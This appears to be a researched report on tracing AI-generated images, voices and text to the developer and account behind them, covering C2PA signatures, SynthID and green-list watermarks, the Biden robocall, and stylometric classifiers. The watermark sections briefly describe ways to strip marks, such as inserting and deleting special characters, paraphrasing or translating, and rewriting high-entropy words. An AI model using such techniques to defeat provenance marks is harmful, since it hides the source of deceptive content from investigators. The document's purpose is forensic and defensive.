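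OpenAI reports "detected" if the validation state is either "trusted" or "valid". In C2PA's terminology, a manifest is "valid" when the hash and signature are correct, even if no recognised authority confirms the signer's identity. If OpenAI uses the word in the same way, a forger could get a real photograph reported as "detected" by signing it with a certificate they made in OpenAI's name. OpenAI may have other safeguards against this, but it would be safer to accept only "trusted" as confirmation.

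If another company signed the manifest, the API returns "not_detected" but may name that company as the issuer, giving the investigator someone to ask next. If the state is "invalid", OpenAI warns against relying on the manifest.

An investigator should also distinguish a negative result from no result. The API returns an error for a malformed or unsupported file, and it doesn't accept audio longer than 60 seconds. It returns no C2PA entry for audio, because it checks audio only for the watermark. Software that counted errors and absent entries as negative results would treat checks that were never run as evidence that the file didn't come from OpenAI's models.

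OpenAI warns that even when a check correctly finds no signal, its models may still have produced the content. The company also tells users not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from any result. According to its help page, a detected signal doesn't mean the content is accurate, unedited or in its proper context. If a picture of a riot carries a genuine OpenAI signature, for example, a satirist could have made it and a stranger could have later posted it as news.

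OpenAI may also have logs, which would let it trace an artifact further than an outsider could. A generation time accurate to the second would narrow a day's 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages to about 29,000, only some of which would involve pictures. The model's name would narrow the search further. OpenAI could then compare the remaining pictures with the artifact, although the link to an account would come from the log rather than the metadata.

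The public check examines only the uploaded file, so it exposes very few people compared with a search of everyone's outputs. The people shown in that file are still at risk. OpenAI excludes API checks from zero data retention, so a school that uploads a sexual deepfake of a pupil through the API can't rely on that arrangement to keep OpenAI from storing it.

### How metadata gets lost

OpenAI acknowledges that people can strip metadata and that ordinary handling can destroy it. A screenshot is a new file that records only what was on the screen, so it doesn't include the original's manifest. A program that converts a PNG to a JPEG also writes a new file, and will probably omit the manifest unless it supports C2PA. Social networks typically compress uploads to save space and discard metadata, partly because a photograph's metadata may reveal where someone lives.

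If a program resizes the picture and copies the old manifest across, the hash won't match and the state becomes "invalid". A harmless resize can look the same as a malicious edit at this point.

The SynthID watermark is meant to cover such losses, but OpenAI did not announce it for images until May 2026, whereas it began adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. A screenshot of a ChatGPT picture from 2025 would normally carry neither the credentials nor the watermark.

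Suppose that 10% of harmful OpenAI pictures still have their metadata when they reach an investigator, and 80% of the newer ones still have their watermark. If the losses were independent, the share of newer pictures with at least one signal would be

1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = 82%

Metadata would therefore add only two percentage points to the coverage, and probably less in practice, because most files that keep their metadata are untouched and keep their watermark too. If the detector finds every surviving signal and makes no false matches, finding no signal in a newer picture would lower a 5% starting chance that it came from OpenAI's model to about 0.9%. For a picture from 2025, with 10% coverage, the chance would fall only to about 4.5%.

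The watermark may be less durable than Google's laboratory tests suggest. In July 2026 an eWeek reporter found that OpenAI's tool recognised an original ChatGPT image but not a screenshot of it. The test was very small, and the reporter doesn't say how the screenshot had changed the picture, but investigators usually receive copies of this kind.

### A genuine signature on a false picture

A correct signature shows that someone signed a particular file with a particular key, but not that the statements in the manifest are true. The camera maker Nikon found this out in 2025. That August, it introduced a C2PA-based service on its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and others who need trustworthy pictures.

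By September, Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, had found a flaw that let people obtain fraudulent signatures. He used it to make the camera put a valid Nikon signature on an AI-generated image of a pug piloting a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The cryptography itself worked as intended.

Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company then confirmed it would revoke all the certificates it had issued. Revocation helps only if the checking software looks for it, and heise online's *Photo news* notes that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images. Revocation also withdraws support from genuine photographs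 signed with the same certificates.

The Nikon flaw made a fake look real, but with OpenAI's signature, as with Google's watermark, the more tempting deception is to discredit a real picture. Someone could upload the photograph to ChatGPT, ask for a trivial change and circulate the result, which might carry OpenAI's genuine signature and watermark. The best defence is to look for a copy that predates the generation time in the manifest, which would show that the scene didn't originate with ChatGPT.

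### The fake picture of Senator McConnell

People can easily confuse the company that developed a watermark with the company whose AI made the image. Mitch McConnell went to hospital on 14 June 2026 and had hardly appeared in public since when, on 7 July, an account on X posted a fake picture of him in hospital. Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture. Headlines credited Google's watermark, so some readers may have concluded that Google's AI had made the picture.

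*FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) describes how the fact-checking site Lead Stories uploaded the photo to OpenAI's verification service. The service found a SynthID watermark indicating OpenAI's tools, so they probably made the photo. Payne also points out tangled tubes and waxy skin, which suggest that the photo is AI-generated but give little evidence of which company's AI made it.

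The attribution depends on OpenAI's service recognising only OpenAI's version of the watermark. eWeek's test supports this, because the service didn't recognise images from Gemini. Gemini also didn't detect a ChatGPT image. Neither eWeek nor The Next Web specifies which detector Snopes used. If it was Gemini, Snopes's result would be hard to reconcile with Payne's unless the two organisations checked different pictures. Payne's result is the better evidence of origin because it came from the service designed to identify OpenAI's output.

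The result did not identify the person who made the picture, which would have required OpenAI's logs.

A few days later, on 12 July, McConnell's office released a photograph of him with his wife, and many people on social media claimed that it was AI-generated or dated from 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, reports that PolitiFact's fact-checkers tried the same OpenAI tool and Google's, and neither found a signal. That result was consistent with a real photograph, but also with a fake that came from another company's model or had lost its marks.

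PolitiFact therefore asked two forensic experts, Matthew Stamm and Hany Farid, to examine the photograph. Stamm's laboratory analysed the pixels, and Farid's team studied features including the faces and lighting. Neither found evidence of AI generation. McConnell was also holding a newspaper that matched that day's Washington Post sports page, which is good evidence against the 2023 theory. Stamm said nobody can be certain when a photograph was taken once it has been shared online, because sending it can change the metadata. Some doubt therefore remained about the real photograph despite several kinds of evidence, whereas a single upload had exposed the fake.

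### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make their systems' output "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty covers synthetic images, audio, video and text, as far as marking is technically feasible. According to the European Commission, the transition period for older systems ended on 2 December, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

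This duty covers only whether an AI made something. Identifying which AI made it is mostly a by-product, because a signature identifies the signer and each provider's detector recognises that provider's marks.

The European Commission's code of practice sets out one way to comply. For images, audio and video, signatories must generally use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, but further details of its origin are optional.

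The code also relaxes the rule on protecting signing keys for models that run on the user's own computer. This is realistic, but a user who can extract the key can sign anything with it. A developer should therefore use separate keys for a downloadable program and its hosted service.

Signatories must offer a detector, in principle for free. Freshfields' *The final Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that smaller providers may charge heavy users in some circumstances, but that police, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers always get free access without volume limits. OpenAI's API has strict rate limits, and the company considers requests to raise them case by case. A European fact-checker may therefore be entitled to more checks than the standard limits allow.

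An investigator who doesn't know which company made a picture may now have to try several detectors. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They could use a shared detector, a standard interface that sends each query to the right company, or a readable marker in the content that shows which detector to use. Google's SynthID.com already covers four companies, but a common system would also help with pictures from less obvious sources.

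The code leaves both logging and fingerprinting (in Puccetti's sense) optional. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, notes that either method needs a registry database. A provider that skips both will have no record to consult once someone has removed the marks.

IPTC also says that signatories should preserve existing metadata, where feasible, when their AI transforms a file. Their terms must forbid users from deliberately removing it, though this ban will deter few blackmailers.

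The European Commission listed 103 signatories to this part of the code on 18 November. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, was not among them. It must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to do so.

### What California adds

California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942, passed in 2024) is more directly useful for attribution. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, delayed its start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

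The Act requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must include, as far as feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. OpenAI's sample response shows a company, a model and a time, but no separate version number or identifier.

Providers must also offer a free detection tool that displays these details without revealing personal information. The Act bars them from keeping uploaded content longer than compliance requires, which should protect the pupil in the deepfake better than OpenAI's API terms do. From 2027, the amendment also forbids large online platforms from knowingly removing provenance data where avoiding this is technically feasible. This could preserve many of the manifests that uploads now destroy, though it won't help with screenshots.

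The unique identifier could make tracing an account much less intrusive. If a developer stored each identifier with the account that received the picture, it could look up one entry instead of comparing the artifact with everyone's outputs. But neither the Act nor the EU code requires developers to keep these records, so a developer can mark every picture and offer a free detector, yet be unable to trace a marked picture to an account.

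## The Biden robocall: from a voice's acoustic traces to an account

Signed metadata doesn't help an investigator who has only a recording of a phone call. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". Outsiders had neither the original audio file nor a watermark like the one OpenAI now puts in its audio, so they had to analyze the sound of the call.

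Within a week, the security firm Pindrop publicly linked the voice to ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI speech, and Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the user responsible. Anyone with enough samples of synthetic speech could try to trace the voice to a company, but only ElevenLabs could search its accounts.

### How a synthetic voice leaves traces

Many text-to-speech systems work in two stages. An acoustic model turns the text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech should have at each frequency over time. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a playable waveform. The spectrogram usually leaves out how the individual sound waves line up in time, so the vocoder has to fill in that detail, and different vocoders leave different small regularities in the audio. *Synthetic Speech Source Tracing using Metric Learning* (2025) describes earlier tracing methods,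 some of which identify the acoustic model and vocoder jointly, while others look for a single component, such as the vocoder.

Sounds such as "f" and "s" are often revealing. A speaker makes them by forcing air through a narrow gap, and a speech system may not reproduce the resulting hiss accurately. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024), written by Pindrop's chief executive, reports strong traces in phrases containing "preference" and "difference", and weak ones in "What a bunch of malarkey". It also reports that traces were weaker in phrases Biden often uses. But the malarkey phrase also contains few hissing sounds, so this example doesn't show which explanation accounts for its weak traces.

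An ordinary phone line makes tracing harder because it carries little sound above 4 kHz, where much of the energy of an "s" lies.

Some newer speech systems produce the waveform with a neural codec, a program also used to compress ordinary recordings. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector trained on codec traces may mistake genuine compressed speech for a fake. Systems from two companies may also leave similar traces if they use the same codec.

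### Pindrop's comparison

Pindrop removed silence and noise from the 39-second recording, reduced it to phone quality and divided it into 155 quarter-second segments. A neural network turned the sound into what the company calls a "fakeprint", a list of numbers much like the embeddings used to search text. Pindrop compared this with 122 speech systems and reported a 99% likelihood that the voice came from "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components". Pindrop sells deepfake detection, so it had a commercial interest in a confident answer.

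Pindrop's method is proprietary, but Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, describe a similar one in full. In training, their program learns a reference point for each known system. It then turns a new recording into an embedding and calculates its cosine similarity to each reference point, as Krishna and colleagues' search did with stored texts. The system with the highest similarity comes first in the ranking. A common way to turn such a ranking into percentages is the softmax formula, in which s_k is the similarity to system k and c is a constant that sharpens the differences:

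share of system k = e^(c·s_k) / (e^(c·s_1) + e^(c·s_2) + … + e^(c·s_K))

Suppose there are three known systems, c is 10, and a recording has similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The first system gets 99.1%. Suppose another recording comes from a system that isn't on the list, and its similarities are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The first system again gets 99.1%, because the formula uses only the gaps between the similarities.

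This is the closed-set problem, in which a classifier that can return only names on its list will return one of them even when the true source is missing. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) describes closed-set methods as unsuitable for real cases, since nobody can expect to have samples from every generator. Balasubramaniyan doesn't explain how Pindrop calculated its 99% or whether the calculation allowed for an unlisted system. The phrase "similar components" covers software closely related to ElevenLabs', but a developer accused of making a deepfake would want to know how likely that alternative was.

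An open-set classifier can also return "unknown". One way is to do so whenever the highest similarity is below a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the first recording in the example would still get a name, but the second would be labeled "unknown".

### Two scores from the same classifier

ElevenLabs offers a free classifier that estimates whether its own software made a recording. Bloomberg's reporters obtained the robocall from New Hampshire's attorney general and uploaded it. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that the classifier gave a likelihood of 2% for this recording and 84% for the copy that Pindrop had cleaned.

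Pindrop cites the 84% score as validation of its own result. The score gives some support, but Pindrop had cleaned the file first, which can affect the score. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, also concluded that ElevenLabs' software had probably made the voice. He had used the same classifier, so his conclusion and Pindrop's check could share an error. Murphy and colleagues don't report Lyu's score or whether he had cleaned his copy.

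The 2% result was a miss, and a developer should not use a miss like this to deny responsibility. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum indicated that the classifier worked only on the raw file. ElevenLabs' help page *AI speech classifier* gives 99% precision and 80% recall for unmodified files. Recall means sensitivity. Precision is the share of flagged files that came from ElevenLabs, and it depends on the mix of files in the test.

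If half of the test files came from ElevenLabs, those figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.8%. Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% chance that ElevenLabs made a recording, since its software was widely used. For an unmodified file, a positive result would raise this to about 98% and a negative result would lower it to about 8%. For a phone recording, a negative result would be much weaker evidence against ElevenLabs, because the classifier fails to detect more of its speech.

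A developer's classifier may also not be up to date with its models. ElevenLabs warned on one version of the tool's web page that the tool did not reliably recognise speech from the company's own V3 model.

### Newer results on unseen systems and poor recordings

Researchers have made considerable progress on the closed-set problem since the robocall. Neamtu and colleagues used synthetic speech from 140 systems in 51 languages. After they merged different versions of the same system, their program identified the right one of 110 known groups 99.76% of the time. Merging made the task easier, but it also means the program may identify a product family but not the version.

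The researchers kept 20 other systems out of training, using ten to set the threshold for "unknown" and ten to test it. With the threshold set to recognise 95% of recordings from unseen systems as unknown, the program wrongly rejected only 2.04% of recordings from known systems. It would still attribute the other 5% of recordings from unseen systems to a known system, probably one that sounds similar. On an older version of the collection, its accuracy on unseen systems was 89.20%, compared with 44.82% for an earlier method.

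Investigators have trouble mostly with new systems, so *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) holds out the 14 English-language systems that the latest update added to the same collection.

Another approach doesn't need a fixed list of candidate systems. *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing* (2025) adapts methods from speaker recognition to compare a recording with reference fingerprints, which can come from systems that weren't in the training data. This suits a developer, who needs to check only its own models. The developer can generate as many reference samples as it needs and play them through a phone line before the comparison.

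Poor recordings remain a serious problem. Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, trained classifiers on clean speech and then compressed the test recordings. The scores are Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result across sources, with 100 as the maximum. One classifier scored 98 at telling three to five speech systems apart in clean recordings. Compression reduced its score as follows:

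| Compression of the recording | Points lost |
|---|---|
| DAC, a neural codec, at 9.4 kbit/s | About 0 |
| Opus at 16 kbit/s | About 11 |
| Opus at 6 kbit/s | More than 39 |
| MP3 at 8 kbit/s | 53.5 |

A second task was to identify which of four neural codecs had produced the speech. The same MP3 setting lowered the score by 70.3 points to about 21, no better than guessing. A scaled-down version of Neamtu and colleagues' method also lost more than 50 points under the worst compression in each task.

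None of these settings exactly reproduces a phone call. The closest test removed everything above 4 kHz, which reduced the scores by 14.8 points more than predicted from Shi's measures of sound quality. Shi did not test whether training on compressed speech would recover the losses. Pindrop works with phone audio and had deliberately reduced the robocall to phone quality, so its system may have performed better than Shi's.

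### From the company to an account

The report that ElevenLabs found the user rests on one anonymous source, who told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs had learned of Pindrop's findings that week and had suspended the creator's account after tracing the audio. ElevenLabs said it could not comment on specific incidents. A Concord Monitor blog, summarising another newspaper's story, credits the news to company officials, but this may be a loose retelling of Bloomberg's report.

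ElevenLabs has been more open about its general ability to trace audio. According to TweakTown, it claimed before the robocall that it could link any clip to a specific user. *AI platforms are grappling with a flood of user-generated content* (Sloan, 2024) reports that ElevenLabs's chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, repeated the claim in April 2024. These statements make the anonymous account plausible, but they don't confirm that ElevenLabs traced this recording.

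ElevenLabs hasn't explained how it searched. It may not have needed to analyse the sound, because users of a text-to-speech service type in the words they want spoken. If the company had kept those scripts, it could have transcribed the call and searched for the text. A script of about 100 words on such a specific subject would produce few accidental matches. The company would have had to exclude requests made after 21 January, since journalists and researchers might have typed in the transcript to try to recreate the voice.

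Such a search also corrects mistakes in the first step. If Pindrop had wrongly named ElevenLabs, the company would probably have found no matching script. A private enquiry is therefore safer than a public accusation, but Pindrop published ElevenLabs' name on 25 January, a day or two before Bloomberg reported the suspension.

On 6 February, the New Hampshire Department of Justice acknowledged the media reports about ElevenLabs in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) but said it could not confirm them. Investigators had found the company behind the calls, Life Corporation of Texas, by tracing the calls through the telephone network, so they did not need to know which AI had made the voice.

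### The magician's account

Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, came forward as the recording's maker on 23 February. In NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), he said he had made it with ElevenLabs in less than 20 minutes for $1, and that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired him for $150. Kramer soon admitted organising the calls.

Carpenter gave NBC what he said was the original audio file, which was more complete and of higher quality than the recordings of the call. He also showed reporters a message in which ElevenLabs told him it had closed his account "due to unusual activity". ElevenLabs didn't mention the robocall in the message, and Carpenter had also imitated Senator Lindsey Graham for Kramer, so the company could have closed the account for another reason. But Carpenter said this happened days after news of the robocall broke, which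 fits Bloomberg's report.

His account is better evidence about the tool than Pindrop's percentage, because he had first-hand knowledge and was admitting to something that could get him into trouble. The original file could have provided an even stronger test, because ElevenLabs could have compared it with its logs and run its classifier on audio that a phone line hadn't degraded. NBC doesn't report that anyone did this.

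The main public record is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator. It states that the maker used ElevenLabs' software, but it cites only articles by Pindrop and NBC for this, so it adds no independent evidence about the tool.

The order contains strong evidence about the people involved. Carpenter had deleted his emails at Kramer's request, but the FCC obtained copies from Kramer by subpoena. They show that Kramer sent the script at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January and received two versions of the recording at 10:13. ElevenLabs could have used those times to narrow its search to a 76-minute window.

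The FCC also found that the firm placing the calls had added a final sentence that was not in the imitated Biden voice. A search for an exact copy of the whole recording would therefore have failed, even though most of it came from a single source.

Finding the account would have led investigators to Carpenter, who said he thought the campaigns had authorised his work. It would not by itself have identified Kramer, who wrote the script and chose the recipients. Kramer's name came out because Carpenter went to the press, and the telephone records separately led to Kramer. Murphy and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether ElevenLabs had given the authorities the payment details it required from users who cloned voices.

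### What the courts decided

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for sending the calls under a false number. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges, which concerned voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer's lawyers called the primary a meaningless straw poll and pointed out that Biden was not a declared candidate. They did not deny that Kramer was behind the calls, so the acquittal doesn't weaken the attribution.

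Kramer lost a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that on 21 November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay the voters $22,500 in total and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer says he will not pay this or the FCC's fine.

Kramer never appeared in the civil case. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that a defendant in default concedes the plaintiffs' factual allegations. The civil case therefore didn't test the acoustic evidence either, and his liability didn't depend on which company's software had produced the voice.

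## Experiments in recognising a model by its text

ElevenLabs' classifier had to work from the sound of a poor recording. A developer that watermarks its text has an easier job, because it chose the pattern and holds the key to detect it. If a text has no watermark, an investigator has to rely on the model's typical writing style.

### Counting green words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a watermark that changes these probabilities. The software uses a secret key and the previous token to sort the vocabulary anew at each step into a "green list" and a "red list", then makes the green tokens slightly more likely.

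A developer with the key can rebuild the lists for any text and count the green tokens. If s of the T tokens are green, and g is the share that chance would produce, the score is

z = (s − gT) / sqrt(g(1 − g)T)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds chance. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the tokens are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Roughly 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

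The same proportion of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a short text. The chances below use the normal curve, which is only approximate for the shortest text:

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

The formula also treats the tokens as independent. If a human-written ransom note repeats one phrase ten times, the formula counts that phrase's green tokens ten times, and the note may reach a high score by accident. A well-designed detector therefore counts a repeated phrase only once.

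### A watermark that keeps the usual word choices

A green list makes some words more common. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how Claude avoids this by using a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that began with a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022. These methods don't change the word probabilities, but replace the random draw with one that depends on the key and the preceding few words.

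Anthropic's example is the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". In Aaronson's version, the key gives each candidate word a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Suppose "overcast" has p = 0.6 and r = 0.7, while "grey" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.9. Their scores are 0.55 and 0.77, so the software writes "grey". Over many sentences, the software still picks "overcast" 60% of the time. A detector with the key can work out r for each word in a text and check whether the numbers are unusually high.

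Both kinds of watermark work only where the model has several acceptable words to choose from. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only acceptable word is "Mathematica", so that word carries no signal. Anthropic says that code generally has less watermarking than other text for the same reason, although comments can carry some. A watermark will therefore help a developer less in identifying the source of malware than of a fake news article.

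### Which services mark their text

Text watermarks were rare until recently. *Indicator Watermarking*, a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, found one in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but none in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5. EU law then pushed the other companies to add them.

Anthropic now has the broader coverage of the two newcomers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies worldwide, in Claude's own apps, in the programming interface and through cloud partners. It covers every model launched since 2 August 2026 and some older ones, such as Claude Fable 5. One exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose text may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. An offender could change these settings without knowing about watermarks.

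OpenAI's default coverage is narrower, covering only the EU. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company plans to release its method, textGrain, as open source. Google has already published SynthID code for other developers' models, according to InfoQ (2026).

Claude's detector should find no watermark in text from another developer's model, even if that developer also uses SynthID-Text, because each company has its own key. A reliable detection is therefore evidence of which company's model produced the text, but like OpenAI's signals, it contains no information about the user.

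A watermark hit also shows only that Claude was involved. If someone writes a threat in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word and the translation carries the watermark. Proofreading changes much less of the text. The threatening letter whose spelling the woman asked a chatbot to correct would match a log of outputs almost perfectly, but the few corrected words would probably contain too little signal for a detector. Checking both the log and the watermark could therefore help a developer distinguish a letter its model wrote from one that somebody pasted in.

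### How much editing a watermark survives

According to Rijo, OpenAI's tests had a target false positive rate of 1%, and its detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages when they were 200 tokens long and about 95% when they were 400 tokens long. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where a model has less choice of words.

After 25% of the words changed, detection fell to 17%. With the same false positive rate and complete coverage, here is what a developer could conclude if it started with a 5% chance that its model wrote the text:

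| Text | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 81% | 1.1% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 47% | 4.2% |

A miss on an edited text leaves the developer almost where it started.

The fall is so steep partly because each change damages more than one position. In the green-list scheme, replacing a word also changes the list for the next word, so if a quarter of the words change at random, about 0.75², or 56%, of the positions remain intact. The z-score of 4.2 in the earlier example would fall to about 2.4. If the watermark used the four preceding words, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the positions would remain intact, and z would be about 1.0. Using more preceding words makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out, but it also makes editing more damaging.

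Deliberate attacks can remove a watermark more effectively than random edits. The Decoder reports that OpenAI called it "trivial" to get around an earlier version of its text watermark, for example by having the model insert a special character between words and then deleting those characters. This works because the model chose each word based partly on the special character before it, which the detector no longer sees. Translating the text or having another model rewrite it has a similar effect. United Nations University describes a 2025 attack that rewrites only the words where the model had the most freedom, which carry most of the signal.

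### Telling five chatbots apart

Without a watermark, a developer can still try to recognise its model's text by the style. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural network on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

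To find out what the network had learned, they altered the answers and trained it again:

| Change to the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Words shuffled into random order | 88.9% |
| Only the layout kept, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% |

Word choice matters more than word order. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. An offender would probably delete an opening like "Certainly!" before sending a threat, but might not notice that the text used "the" unusually rarely, as Claude's did.

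The fingerprint also seemed to survive rewriting. Accuracy stayed above 91% after another model paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese, and was 58% even after it summarised them. These figures slightly overstate how well the method would work in an investigation, because the network had trained on texts that the same model had rewritten in the same way, and an investigator seldom knows which tool an offender used to disguise a text.

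The five models were also very different from one another. When Sun and colleagues tried four sizes of the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. That may be enough for a developer that only wants to know whether the text came from its own family of models, but not for one that needs to find which version had a faulty safeguard.

### Shorter, similar and rewritten texts

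*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and harder conditions. Eight models each answered 799 prompts: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. The researchers described each answer by its layout, grammar, vocabulary and meaning, and used a simple statistical classifier to identify which model wrote it. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

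| Text available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 81.4% |
| Full paraphrase | 71.9% |
| Answer without its opening, ending, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67.0% |
| Paraphrase with the same features removed | 55.9% |
| 50 words of that stripped paraphrase | 22–27% |

The 81.4% is lower than Sun and colleagues' 97.1%, but this test had more candidates, far fewer training texts and a simpler classifier, so the gap doesn't show that newer models are harder to recognise. The decline within the table is more informative. The classifier does only slightly better than guessing on a 50-word threat that someone has paraphrased and typed out plainly. The last words of an answer were more useful than the first, at 27% compared with 22%.

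The type of writing matters even more. When Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on prompts from a source it hadn't trained on, it was right for 95% of arguments and advice and 88% of creative texts, but only 36% of rewrites and 39% of texts that combined given sources. Reworking somebody else's text leaves less room for a model's own style. *Beyond Via* (2026) found the same difficulty with AI-polished scientific abstracts. Classifiers told two models apart 80–90% of the time, but picked the right one of four families only about 60% of the time. They also fairly often mistook human writing for AI text.

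Closely related models are even harder to tell apart. In six comparisons between pairs of Llama models, Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right 61–72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) likewise reports lower accuracy in identifying the individual model (49.6%) than its family (80.4%).

A particular accusation can be less likely to be right than these accuracy figures suggest. If the eight-way classifier's errors fall evenly on the other seven names, a developer whose model is on the list would face a false positive rate of about 2.7%. If the developer initially put the chance that its model wrote the text at 5%, a match on an unaltered answer would raise it to about 62%, and a match on the stripped paraphrase to only about 32%. Modarres and colleagues warn against using such a result as the only basis for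 a decision about a person.

This calculation also assumes that the true source is one of the eight models. As with synthetic voices, a classifier without an "unknown" option will attribute text from any other model to one of those eight.

### A model's memory of its training order

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* examines which model a text resembles. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for signs of the random order in which the suspected model saw its training data. Another developer's model should not share that order. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of the erased writing are still visible. A language model similarly retains recent training examples better than early ones, as newer examples gradually weaken the traces of older ones.

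Most developers shuffle their training data. If a text has nothing to do with a particular training run, it shouldn't match the late examples better than the early ones, except by chance. The developer can therefore measure how strongly the text's matches line up with the training order, shuffle the order many times on a computer, and measure again:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that line up at least as well) / (number of shuffles + 1)

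If none of 9,999 random shuffles does as well as the real training order, the p-value is 1 in 10,000. This is an exact bound on the false alarm rate, and unlike the error rate of a style classifier, it doesn't depend on which rival models the developer tested. The order in which this developer shuffled its training data should not correlate with text from a competitor's model, even one trained on the same websites, or with a passage from the Gettysburg Address.

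The test needs a lot of text. The less computationally demanding version from Kuditipudi and colleagues looks for runs of eight tokens that the text shares with each batch of training data. They estimate that it needs several hundred thousand tokens, which looks optimistic. With 640,000 tokens from a model called Pythia, the median p-value was 0.30, too high to count as evidence. It fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens, or nearly a million words. The test could help to show that a network of bots has used a model for months, but a letter is far too short for it.

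A more expensive version needs only a few hundred tokens. The developer goes back to a saved copy of the model from shortly before the end of training and repeats the last stage several times with the data in different orders. It then compares how probable the text is under the real model and under the retrained copies:

z = (score under the real model − average score under the copies) / standard deviation of the copies' scores

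Using tiny models trained on children's stories, Kuditipudi and colleagues got p-values below 1 in 1,000 from 320 tokens after repeating only the last 2% of training. They also tried the comparison on OLMo 2, a much larger open model that already had three copies trained with different data orders. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was about 1 in 700, but in a quarter of the trials it was above 6%. The result might be steadier with more than two comparison copies. The p-values from this version are approximate, because exact ones would require retraining many more copies.

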